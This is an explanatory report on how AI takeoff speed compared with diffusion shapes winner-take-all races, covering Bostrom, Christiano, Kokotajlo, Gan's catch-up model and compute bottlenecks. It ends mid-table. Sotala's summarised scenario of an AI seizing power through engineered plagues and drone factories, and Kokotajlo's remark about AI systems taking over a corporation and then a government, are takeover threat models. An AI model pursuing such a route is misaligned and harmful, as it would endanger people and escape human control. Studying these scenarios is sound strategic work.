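# How the speed of AI diffusion relative to takeoff affects winner-take-all races

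## What do AI takeoff, diffusion and a winner-take-all race mean?

In a winner-take-all race, rivals believe that whoever finishes first will gain most of the value or power at stake and the rest will lose it. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect companies or states to race in this way to build systems that far surpass human experts. Whether they are right depends partly on the speeds of takeoff and diffusion. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to far surpassing human experts. Diffusion is the spread of AI capability from the leading project or country to others. If diffusion is faster than takeoff, followers stay close and finishing first may bring little lasting power. If takeoff is faster, a lead of a few months could become a gap that rivals cannot close.

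### Two ways to measure a takeoff

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) used "takeoff" for the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to intelligence far beyond any human's. Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. According to Daniel Kokotajlo's summary for the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The duration matters because governments could negotiate treaties during a slow takeoff but would not have time even to convene a parliament during a fast one.

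*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, explains his reasons for taking a fast takeoff seriously. In his model, the rate at which intelligence grows equals optimization power (the skilled effort going into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the next improvement is). At some point, called the crossover, the system itself begins to supply most of that effort, so each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is exponential when recalcitrance stays constant and faster when it falls. The post's author doubts that the argument holds.

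In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring takeoff by world economic output instead. He defined a takeoff as slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent a year a doubling takes more than two decades, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would mean much faster growth than today's. Kokotajlo checked estimates of world output reaching back to prehistory to see whether past growth fits the same pattern. In that pattern, each doubling follows an earlier one that took at most four times as long. He found two apparent exceptions, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, on much thinner records, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore break a pattern that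 has held for about five thousand years.

"Slow" thus has two quite different meanings. A three-year takeoff is moderate for Bostrom but could well be slow for Christiano. Their definitions also measure different things, since Christiano's is based on output, which rises only when people put AI to work. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over this in a written exchange. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a fast takeoff, pointed out that designing a vaccine can already take just a day, while bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time. He expects world output to stay on trend until a powerful AI wipes out humanity. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* makes a milder claim, that AI may be such a small part of the economy until late in its development that gradual technical progress appears in the output figures as a sudden jump. A government that relied on economic statistics to judge how far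 ahead a rival is might therefore not detect the takeoff until the time to respond had passed.

Defining takeoff by capability is more useful for studying races. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) starts the takeoff at a system that automates machine learning engineering and ends it at one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. His index of capability runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. As an illustration, he assumes the takeoff lasts 18 months, a figure he borrows from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

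### A smooth takeoff can still be fast

The speed of a takeoff is separate from its continuity, so both continuous and discontinuous takeoffs can be fast or slow. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, treats continuity as a measure of how surprising progress is. Progress is continuous if each step follows from the trend before it, and discontinuous if capability jumps.

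Capability in Gan's example follows a smooth equation, so it grows continuously, but the pace is very uneven. The leader takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point of the index and about 3 more to cover the second half. An observer who extrapolated a straight line from the first 15 months would expect another 15 months of warning. Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman systems would follow within a year.

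Yudkowsky adds that continuous causes can have abrupt effects. An hour before physicists in Chicago brought the first nuclear pile to criticality, the pile was almost critical but produced hardly any power. Continuity therefore doesn't guarantee any minimum amount of time to prepare for a takeoff, although it makes one easier to foresee in principle if somebody has the right curve.

### Diffusion, adoption and three ways of being behind

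Diffusion covers every channel by which capability spreads, including published research, staff who change employers, theft and the release of a model for anyone to download. If a laboratory publishes a training method and a foreign competitor uses it to build a stronger model, capability has diffused. Adoption, by contrast, means putting an available capability to use in an economy, a government or an army. If two countries can run the same model, but one uses it in its shipyards and tax offices while the other leaves it to hobbyists, they have equal capability but the first is far ahead in adoption.

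Writers often use "diffusion" for both the spread of AI capabilities to competitors and the adoption of AI across an economy. The talk announcement *AI Policy Tuesdays*, for instance, uses it for the integration of AI into the military and the economy, which this report calls adoption. The distinction matters because a follower might copy the leader's models within months but take years to reorganize its industries around them. The research organization RAND separates the two in its model of competing blocs, which tracks how advanced each bloc's AI is, how widely the bloc has deployed it, and how much hardware and capital it has built up.

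A follower can be behind in three senses. The lag is the calendar time since the leader had the follower's current capability. In Gan's example, it is six months at the start of the takeoff. The capability gap is the difference between their capabilities on the same date, which at that point is about 0.06 on the index. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped improving. In the example it is 12 months, twice the lag, because the follower makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader and has less left to learn as the gap closes.

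The size of the gap that a given lag produces depends on the stage of takeoff, though people often quote the lag as if it were the gap. Early in Gan's takeoff, a six-month lag corresponds to a gap of 6 percent of the index. At the end, a follower only three months behind trails by about half of the index.

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, according to Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the holder's surroundings, so a technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A modern army's rifles and radios are an easy example. People disagree about harder cases even in hindsight. In the discussion under Grace's summary,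 one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world had it used its first atomic bombs against Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. If readers cannot agree on whether the atomic monopoly of 1945 was decisive, we should not expect governments to agree on whether an AI lead is decisive while it is happening.

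### The argument in two branches

With these terms, the argument about diffusion and races can be written as eight premises. The first four describe a world of fast diffusion.

1. The leader's advances reach its rivals quickly compared with the pace of the takeoff.
2. Followers therefore catch up or stay close, and the capability gap remains small.
3. Rivals with comparable capabilities can still retaliate against one another, so deterrence survives.
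4. Nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage, and the reason for a winner-take-all race weakens.

The other four describe slow diffusion.

5. The leader's advances reach its rivals slowly while AI progress accelerates.
6. A lead of months grows into a large capability gap.
7. A gap of that size gives the leader a decisive advantage, or makes its rivals expect one.
8. States then have reason to race, to threaten each other, or to seek an agreement that spares them the race.

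Premises 1 and 5 concern a ratio of two speeds, which can change during a single takeoff, so the same two countries could begin in the first branch and finish in the second. In Gan's calibration, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. If the leader stopped advancing, diffusion alone would halve the gap in about six and a half months. That is fast compared with the leader's progress early in an 18-month takeoff, but slow at the end, when the leader covers half the index in three months.

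There is a general case for expecting the first branch. In a contribution to Grace's post, Christiano observes that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through a coalition, before a small group can use them to become dominant. He reckons that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else, which he considers conceivable but unlikely. According to an essay in Lawfare, acceleration by the leader often even helps competitors catch up faster, because knowledge leaks. In Bostrom's opposing scenario, as summarized by Grace, a project starts its takeoff just behind the leader but is still far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Whether a more gradual takeoff could also end in a decisive advantage remains disputed.

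Premise 3 is more limited than it may seem. If nuclear deterrence survives, it would rule out domination, but Sam Winter-Levy says in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that it leaves room for coercion, intense competition and even the risk of outright war.

Premises 4 and 8, which infer how competitors behave from the size of the gap between them, are the least secure. Close rivals may race harder because either could still win, and a leader with a wide margin may feel able to slow down. The leader can also choose diffusion as a policy. *IAEA Solution* (2022) models states competing for advantages that go to whoever reaches a milestone first, and under some conditions the leader chooses to share discoveries with laggards so that they stay out of the race.

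### A prize that rivals only believe in

The second half of Premise 7 is enough on its own to start a race, because a government bases its decision on what it expects, and nobody can know in advance what the winner will get.

Gan illustrates the mechanism with a model of two governments, each of which either pauses its AI program or advances it. Survival is worth 1 to each government, and strategic control is worth a further amount. A government that advances alone takes all the control, and if both make the same choice they split it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing lowers a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Gan sets the value of control at 4 and says no evidence guides that choice. The last column below applies his formula with control worth only 1.

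| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if control is worth 4 | Payoff if control is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 2.5 | 1.15 |
| Advance | Pause | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Pause | Advance | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Advance | Advance | 1.0 | 0.1 |

When control is worth 4, each government does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. When control is worth 1, each does better by pausing, whatever its rival does. Each government chooses based on what it believes control is worth. If both believe it is worth 4 when it is actually worth 1, they still race, and run a 40 percent risk of catastrophe for a prize that does not justify it.

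If a state believes a rival will gain a decisive advantage through AI, that belief can provoke it to act even if it is wrong. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* says that if China expected the United States to gain such an advantage, it might hinder the American effort, launch a similar project or, in an extreme case, strike first. *Nuclear fallacy*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that a state will race even when catastrophe is likely if it regards defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse than a shared catastrophe. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) lists perception versus reality among the strategic dilemmas of a race to general-purpose, human-level AI.

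The right remedy depends on whether the winner-take-all prize is real. Evidence that followers can catch up might make the race less intense if the prize is an illusion, but if it is real, better information would give both sides a stronger motive to race.

### Who is racing

The racers may be companies, states or blocs of allied states. Gan and *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) model a race between two states and treat each state as a single player. This simplification leaves out the difference between the people who build the most capable system and the people who can use it for national ends.

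Suppose a company is two months ahead of a domestic competitor and seven months ahead of the best foreign company, which gives its country a seven-month lead. If thieves copy the company's latest model for a foreign competitor, the national lead may vanish while the company's lead over its domestic competitor stays the same. A government gains little military power from either lead if its armed forces cannot use the company's system.

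A company's lead may become its government's, but only if the government notices the lead in time and has the means to seize it. In her summary, Grace distinguishes the group that works on a project from the group that controls it, and notes that large powers that anticipate an intelligence explosion may want to monitor the builders or take over. She adds that even if the United States could have dominated the world with the atomic bomb, a small group inside the project would have found that hard to do. Christiano thinks an economically dominant firm is much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to take the world's resources itself.

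## When does a lead of a few months become a decisive advantage?

In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the leading project's lead over its nearest rival with the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts, because rivals are seldom that close together. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will get far enough ahead to overwhelm the others. A takeoff of months or a few years could end either way.

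### How far apart have rivals been?

To find a typical lag, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both regarded as strategically important.

| Technology | Who had it first, by Bostrom's dates | Lag of the other superpower |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 months |
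| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 months |

These lags are longer than a fast takeoff but shorter than a slow one, and they depend on what counts as catching up. The 36-month lag for the fusion bomb appears to run from the American test of November 1952 to the Soviet test of a two-stage bomb in November 1955. In August 1953, the Soviet Union had already tested a simpler device that used some fusion, and counting that test would shorten the lag to nine months.

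All six projects needed factories, rockets or test sites, which AI software does not need. Bostrom's closest comparison is public-key cryptography, a purely mathematical invention. Academics published its two main methods in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s and kept them secret. So a secret can last for years even when rivals need no special equipment to discover it.

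Better surveillance might shorten lags, but Bostrom expects some lag to remain. Some projects have better staff or luck, and a rival that sees a superior approach may need many months to switch to it. One reader in Grace's discussion group objected that a government with access to the leader's code could run it instead. Another replied that the government might first need time to accept that its own approach would lose, and that the code might suit only the leader's hardware.

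Two projects whose takeoffs overlap can still end up with very unequal capabilities. Suppose a takeoff lasts 12 months. The first nine bring the system to the crossover, where it starts to drive its own improvement, and the last three take it to superintelligence. A rival starts six months after the leader. When the leader finishes, the rival is halfway through its own takeoff and three months short of the crossover. Bostrom thinks the leader would then have a decisive advantage and could use it to disable the competing projects.

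He adds that followers may find it harder to copy the leader as they fall further behind. A project with outdated systems may be unable to use the leader's latest discoveries even if it learns about them, much as a cyclist who drops too far behind the rider in front loses shelter from the wind.

### The same lag at ten times the speed

Some invented numbers show why the lag alone settles so little. Suppose the inputs to AI capability (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it) normally grow tenfold a year. The leader's inputs then exceed the follower's by this factor:

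gap = 10^(speed-up × lag in years)

| Speed of progress | Lag | Gap in inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 10 times faster | 6 months | 100,000 times |
| 10 times faster | 2 months | 46 times |
| 10 times faster | 18 days | 3.2 times |

A 100,000-fold lead in inputs may produce a much smaller lead in capability, so it is safer to read the second row as years of progress. At ten times the normal pace, a six-month lag equals five years of normal progress.

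If the follower's lag shrinks in proportion to the speed-up, the capability gap doesn't change. Whether the lag shrinks depends on what causes the speed-up. If each project speeds up by using its own AI, a follower that is six months behind repeats the leader's steps six months later, and the lag stays the same. The lag falls if both projects speed up by drawing on the same public discoveries, because the follower then reaches the leader's current level sooner. Kokotajlo at first overlooked this difference and later revised his argument because of it.

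### Kokotajlo's argument for a gradual takeoff

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) put the chance that a single project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more. Christiano expected the future to resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, and Kokotajlo disagreed with others who had inferred from this that no single project could dominate.

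He argues from history that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. Using the Elo ratings of chess, in which a 400-point lead means winning about 90 percent of the time, he rates Germany in 1939 about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. In a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, he says, only a shortage of ammunition would limit the newer ones. If a 30-year lead was enough then, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.

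Kokotajlo uses a simple model to explain how one project could get far ahead. Each project makes discoveries and either publishes them for everyone to use or hoards them for itself. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most knowledge to work with, so it makes new discoveries slightly faster than the second-best project and pulls away from it. It can do this without ever producing more discoveries than the rest of the world combined.

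The model works only if leaks and espionage do not speed up along with research. Kokotajlo expects them to stay near their present rate, since the people, companies and governments involved would still be human. He notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but an entire economy has far more leaks than one AI project, and England would have had to keep its secrets for decades. Kokotajlo also assumes that investors or a government would support the leading project for about five years without making it sell its discoveries.

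Some of his numbers are inconsistent. In his scenario, the leader begins a year ahead and still has a six-month lead midway through the takeoff, which he equates with a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. That is right only if progress is 30 to 300 times faster than it was then. At 10 to 100 times, six months would be worth 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below the 30 years his historical argument requires.

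The historical argument has its own weakness, since how much a technological lead helps depends on its surroundings. If the German army of 1939 had fought in the Europe of 1910, it could hardly have obtained the fuel, steel and munitions it needed, and its tanks might have run out of fuel before it had conquered much. How much a lead helps also depends on what its holder wants to do with it. When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, most of the serious weapons there dated from a war that had ended in 1989, but the invasion still ended in political defeat.

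### The mistake about hoarded ideas

In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of his earlier argument about decisive strategic advantage (DSA) because he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in time.

Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival gains 100 ideas a year, it needs three years to reach the leader's present level. If everyone becomes ten times as productive, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and needs less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would then have to keep 3,000 ideas to itself.

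Kokotajlo compares two projects that share nothing to identical cars that accelerate one after the other onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that was three seconds ahead on the ramp is still three seconds ahead on the road. If the leader instead makes only 10 percent of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90 percent from public research, which also helps its rival, its lead in ideas grows slightly but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

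Grace made the related point in 2014 that, before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the project.

Kokotajlo still thinks that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common and that one could be decisive. But he now accepts that the more widely a takeoff is distributed, the less likely anyone is to keep such a lead. He guesses that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably give a single corporation a decisive advantage. He imagines the corporation taking over the American government through lobbying and activism rather than war, with AI's help, and probably after its own AI systems have taken over the corporation. Christiano agrees that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and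 that the time this takes will shorten as progress accelerates.

How much leaks will speed up is an open question. One reader of the review suggested that they might speed up less than research does, because espionage and gossip are largely social activities. A project could then hoard more secrets before they got out. Kokotajlo agreed, but was unsure whether this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. He concluded only that a decisive advantage is probably more likely this time than in earlier periods of accelerating growth.

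### A small lead in the right field

So far the argument has treated capability as a single quantity, but a leader might be only slightly ahead overall and far ahead in one field that matters. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), Kaj Sotala asks which abilities an AI would need to dominate, and how good it would have to be at each compared with human defences.

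Sotala describes an AI that is better at biological warfare than humanity is at defending against it, and moderately good at logistics and production. It releases plagues that devastate society, then uses drone factories it bought legally to build its own infrastructure and take over abandoned facilities. The AI doesn't need to be vastly more intelligent than people to do this. If attack is easier than defence, a small edge in one crucial skill could be enough for a decisive advantage.

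Sotala bases the claim about attack and defence on the work of security expert Bruce Schneier, who argues that attackers adopt new technology sooner and need to succeed only once, while defenders have to succeed every time. Schneier also says that society usually wins anyway, because attackers cannot do enough damage to destroy it. It is unclear whether that will remain true as technology advances.

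Sotala sets several conditions on this route. An AI that depends on power stations run by people needs to keep those people alive until it can run the stations itself. If it values the lives of existing people, it must find less destructive methods, which may require greater ability. An attacker also has more reason to use a weapon it can aim, because an indiscriminate one may destroy resources the attacker needs. But an AI that expects people to destroy it soon may attack before it is sure it can rebuild.

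Sotala writes about an AI acting against humanity, and only part of the argument applies to a contest between states. A government has its own population to protect, so it could not safely release a plague that might spread back across its borders. It might still find a more selective weapon, perhaps a cyberattack, that a close follower could not defend against. A small gap in overall capability would therefore be only weak evidence that nobody has a decisive advantage.

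### When the rivals have advanced AI too

The obvious reply to Kokotajlo and Sotala is that the world will have changed by the time the leader acts. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page on the AI risk wiki Issawiki, reconstructs this as Christiano's view. If someone released a self-improving AI into today's world, even Christiano would presumably expect it to dominate. But in a gradual takeoff, the runners-up have AI almost as capable as the leader's, so they can fight back fairly effectively and soon reach the level the leader had when the conflict began.

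By then the leader has advanced further, so the reply depends on a nearly equal system providing a nearly equal defence. That is plausible in production or conventional war, where being slightly worse usually means losing slightly more, but less plausible where a single successful attack can decide the outcome, as in Sotala's example. The wiki also describes a case in which AI progresses gradually until it is somewhat below human level in general intelligence, then very fast once it crosses a threshold. Rivals who were nearly equal to the leader before the threshold could be far behind soon after.

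Rivals could also pool their efforts. In his contribution to Grace's summary, Christiano expects allies to share technology until at most a handful of factions remain. He expects this even in wartime, when fear of strengthening an enemy discourages sharing.

Kokotajlo gave two answers to the objection about coalitions. The first was that AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face, which makes it harder to share than the products of an economy. That was reasonable in 2019, but it becomes less convincing as AI systems take over the research, since allies could share a trained model by copying a file. The second was that a successful coalition is just another project, which could gain a decisive advantage itself. This is true, but a coalition of most of the world is a much less alarming winner than one company or state, and Kokotajlo concedes that the description fits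 such a group less well.

Coalitions don't always form against the stronger side, either. Readers of Grace's summary discussed the conquests of Mexico and Peru, where a few hundred Spaniards defeated empires of millions. Disease and local rebels both contributed heavily to these victories. The rebels joined the Spaniards in large numbers, mistakenly believing they would keep their privileges afterwards. Kokotajlo said an AI could find allies in the same way, perhaps by advising one side in a war between human factions.

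### Could software alone provide the acceleration?

Kokotajlo's correction applies to progress that everybody shares. It would matter much less if the acceleration happened inside the leading project, as it would in a software intelligence explosion. There, AI systems do the research that improves AI software. Better software lets the project run more or smarter AI researchers on the same chips, and they improve the software further. The project needs no new factories and does not have to publish anything.

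In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organization Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) ask whether software progress would speed up or fizzle out. Each improvement adds to the research workforce but uses up one of the easier discoveries. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. In the simplest version of the model, where computing power imposes no limit, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

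An explosion requires an r above 1. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the last, and progress accelerates until it approaches some physical limit. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress soon becomes very slow.

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) estimate that a software intelligence explosion, if one happens, has about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. They give about a 20 percent chance to more than ten years of progress in less than one. These figures are judgments based on a model with very uncertain inputs. In the example with tenfold annual growth, three years of progress in one year would turn an unchanged six-month lag into a gap of about 32 times on average.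 Ten years of progress in one would turn it into a gap of 100,000 times.

The lag would be least likely to shrink by itself in a takeoff driven by automated AI research. A rival with its own automated researchers would repeat the leader's acceleration six months later. To shorten the lag, it would have to obtain the leader's methods or models, or have much more computing power.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

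The main objection is that AI research requires experiments as well as ideas, and experiments require chips. A million automated researchers would be of limited use if most of them had to wait for computing time. The research organization Epoch makes this argument, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes and answers it.

Economists express the problem with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

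research output = [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here C is the computing power available for experiments, L is the amount of research labour, human or artificial, and a is the weight of computing power. ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and adding labour without adding chips eventually stops helping. With equal weights and both inputs starting at 1, even unlimited labour can speed up research only by a fixed factor.

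| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −0.43 | 0.70 | about 5 times |
| −0.20 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.10 | 0.91 | about 1,000 times |

Small differences in the elasticity therefore separate a modest acceleration from an enormous one. Epoch says it knows of no good estimate for AI research, so it uses estimates from other parts of the economy as a guide. One of these, by Oberfield and Raval (2014), is about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were like manufacturing, a software intelligence explosion would end soon after it began.

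The comparison is open to doubt because the formula treats the two inputs alike. An elasticity of 0.7 therefore also implies that unlimited computing power, with a fixed number of researchers, would make research only about five times faster. Someone who applied the formula when people still calculated by hand would have concluded that modern chips could hardly matter. Yet computing power for AI experiments has grown around 100-million-fold since 2012, much more than the number of researchers, and this growth has clearly mattered a great deal. A low elasticity is therefore unlikely to hold over such a wide range. It could still hold for some months, which may be all the time laboratories have to reorganize their work during an explosion.

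Direct evidence from AI companies is scarce and contradictory. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily labour can replace computing power (the elasticity of substitution), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Its first specification implies that labour can readily replace computing power. Its second assumes that useful experiments must grow with the most advanced models, and implies that labour can't. Which result is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. More efficient software lets them run more of these on the same chips, but it helps much less if every important idea needs a test at full scale.

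*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reaches a more pessimistic result by a different method. It takes annual growth rates of about 1.3 for computing power, 0.85 for labour and 1.1 for software, and gives computing power two-thirds of the weight in research. Combined research inputs then grow at about 1.15, so r is 1.1 divided by 1.15, or slightly below 1. If labour increases while the number of chips stays fixed, the effective r falls to about a third of that, far below what an explosion requires. The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions, and the post proposes experiments to test them, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they achieve.

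For now, experts are relying mostly on intuition. According to *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process*, researchers cannot yet measure the most important unknown in its model of automated research on a fixed stock of chips, and there is no historical analogue. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who are sceptical of a rapid explosion, disagree with the AI Futures Project most about this unknown.

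A bottleneck would reduce the danger of a runaway lead without removing it. If research could become at most five times faster, and all progress accelerated by that much, a six-month lag that did not shrink would equal two and a half years of progress at the normal pace. At the growth rate in the earlier example, that would be about a 316-fold gap. The actual gap would be smaller, because software progress would speed up but the supply of chips would keep growing at its old rate.

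The bottleneck also affects who could win. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish the software loop from two broader ones. In the first, AI also improves chip design, and in the second, the "full-stack" loop, AI expands chip production as well. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company. If a shortage of chips stalls software progress, further acceleration has to involve the many countries and industries that make chips, and power would probably be more widely spread.

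## How long does a follower need to catch up?

If a follower does all its own research, it must repeat the leader's steps, so catching up takes roughly as long as its lag. Catching up takes longer for a follower that mostly copies, because it has less left to copy as the gap closes. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, which is mainly about whether a treaty to pause AI could last, turns this difference into a formula for the catch-up time.

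### Two sources of progress

In the simplest version of the model, the follower's capability grows each month at this speed:

follower's speed = a + δG

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, in units of capability per month. G is the capability gap between the leader and the follower, and δ (delta) is the share of that gap that diffusion closes each month, so δG is the follower's monthly progress from diffusion. If the follower catches up, G is zero and all its progress comes from its own research.

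The size of a unit is arbitrary. In the examples below, one unit is the progress the leader makes in a month at its normal pace, so a follower with a six-month lag trails by 6 units.

### After the leader stops

If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

Own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share of what remains. Starting from a gap of G₀, the gap after t months is:

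G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which gives the catch-up time:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

The ratio u compares the follower's progress from diffusion with its progress from its own research at the moment the leader halts.

To compare this with the lag, suppose the follower had been keeping pace. Both were then moving at a + δG₀, so the lag was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing one time by the other leaves only u:

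catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

Without diffusion, u is zero and the catch-up time equals the lag. With any diffusion, the catch-up time is longer, and its ratio to the lag rises without limit as u grows, because the lag reflects a speed the follower could reach only with a distant leader to learn from.

With the 6-month lag and 12-month catch-up time of Gan's main case, the ratio is 2, which requires a u of about 3.9. Diffusion supplies u/(1 + u) of the follower's progress before the halt, or about 80 percent, and δ is about 13 percent a month. The formula gives this course for the following year:

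| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap (units) | Follower's speed (units per month) | Share of progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |

The follower covers more than two-thirds of the distance in the first six months and needs another six months to cover the rest. By the end, it is moving at a fifth of its original speed.

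### Where the 12 months come from

*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), AI Futures Project's set of proposals for regulating American AI companies, puts the American lead over China at about 4 to 8 months and estimates that China would take approximately a year to catch up if the United States halted. The catch-up estimate is longer than the lead because, according to the paper, much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The paper does not derive the one-year estimate from data, and it says the proposals as a whole took "the better part of a week".

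Gan takes the middle of the AI Futures Project's range for the lag and calculates what share of progress diffusion must supply to produce it. The resulting 80 percent is the project's own belief that China depends on American research, expressed in the model's terms, so it is not independent evidence for that belief.

The result is also sensitive to the lag. If catching up takes 12 months, diffusion must supply 94 percent of the follower's progress when the lag is 4 months and 58 percent when it is 8. The forecasters consider both lags plausible, but the two cases have quite different implications for a government deciding whether to protect secrets or restrict chips.

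Gan's full calibration drops the assumption that research moves at a constant speed. Computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the pace of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. AI also improves, so with the same computing power, a system at the end of the takeoff does research ten times as fast as one at the start. Fitting this version to the same lag and catch-up time gives a δ of 10.6 percent a month and an initial diffusion share of 81 percent. Stretching the takeoff from 18 months to 36 hardly changes either figure.

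The calibration implies that, at the same date and level of capability, the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. The leader could match that pace with 1.7 percent of its computing power. A follower that had a tenth of the leader's computing power and used it equally well would reach about 32 percent of the leader's pace. If China's laboratories are that capable on their own, a year is probably too long an estimate of the time they need to catch up.

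Gan tests this by making the follower more self-reliant while keeping its lag at six months:

| Diffusion's share of initial progress | Follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
| None, with equal computing power | 1.00 | 4.4 months |

In the last row, the follower catches up in less time than its lag because the leader made the same progress with fewer chips than the follower has now. So two rivals with the same lag could differ almost threefold in how long they would need to catch up with a leader that stopped.

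### When the leader keeps moving

Leaders usually don't stop, so the more common question is how large the gap becomes while both sides are moving. If the leader advances at a constant speed ν (nu), the gap changes at this rate:

dG/dt = ν − a − δG

The leader's research widens the gap, while the follower's research and diffusion narrow it. Because diffusion strengthens as the gap grows, the two sides eventually balance. Setting the rate of change to zero gives the resting gap:

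resting gap = (ν − a)/δ

In the main case, ν is 1, a is about 0.2 and δ is about 0.13, so the resting gap is 6 units. A gap that starts smaller or larger would move towards 6. At the resting gap, the catch-up time simplifies to ln(ν/a)/δ.

We can now see what happens when AI accelerates research. The table applies the constant-speed formulas to a tenfold acceleration:

| Change | Resting gap | Lag | Catch-up time if the leader then halts |
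|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 units | 6 months | 12 months |
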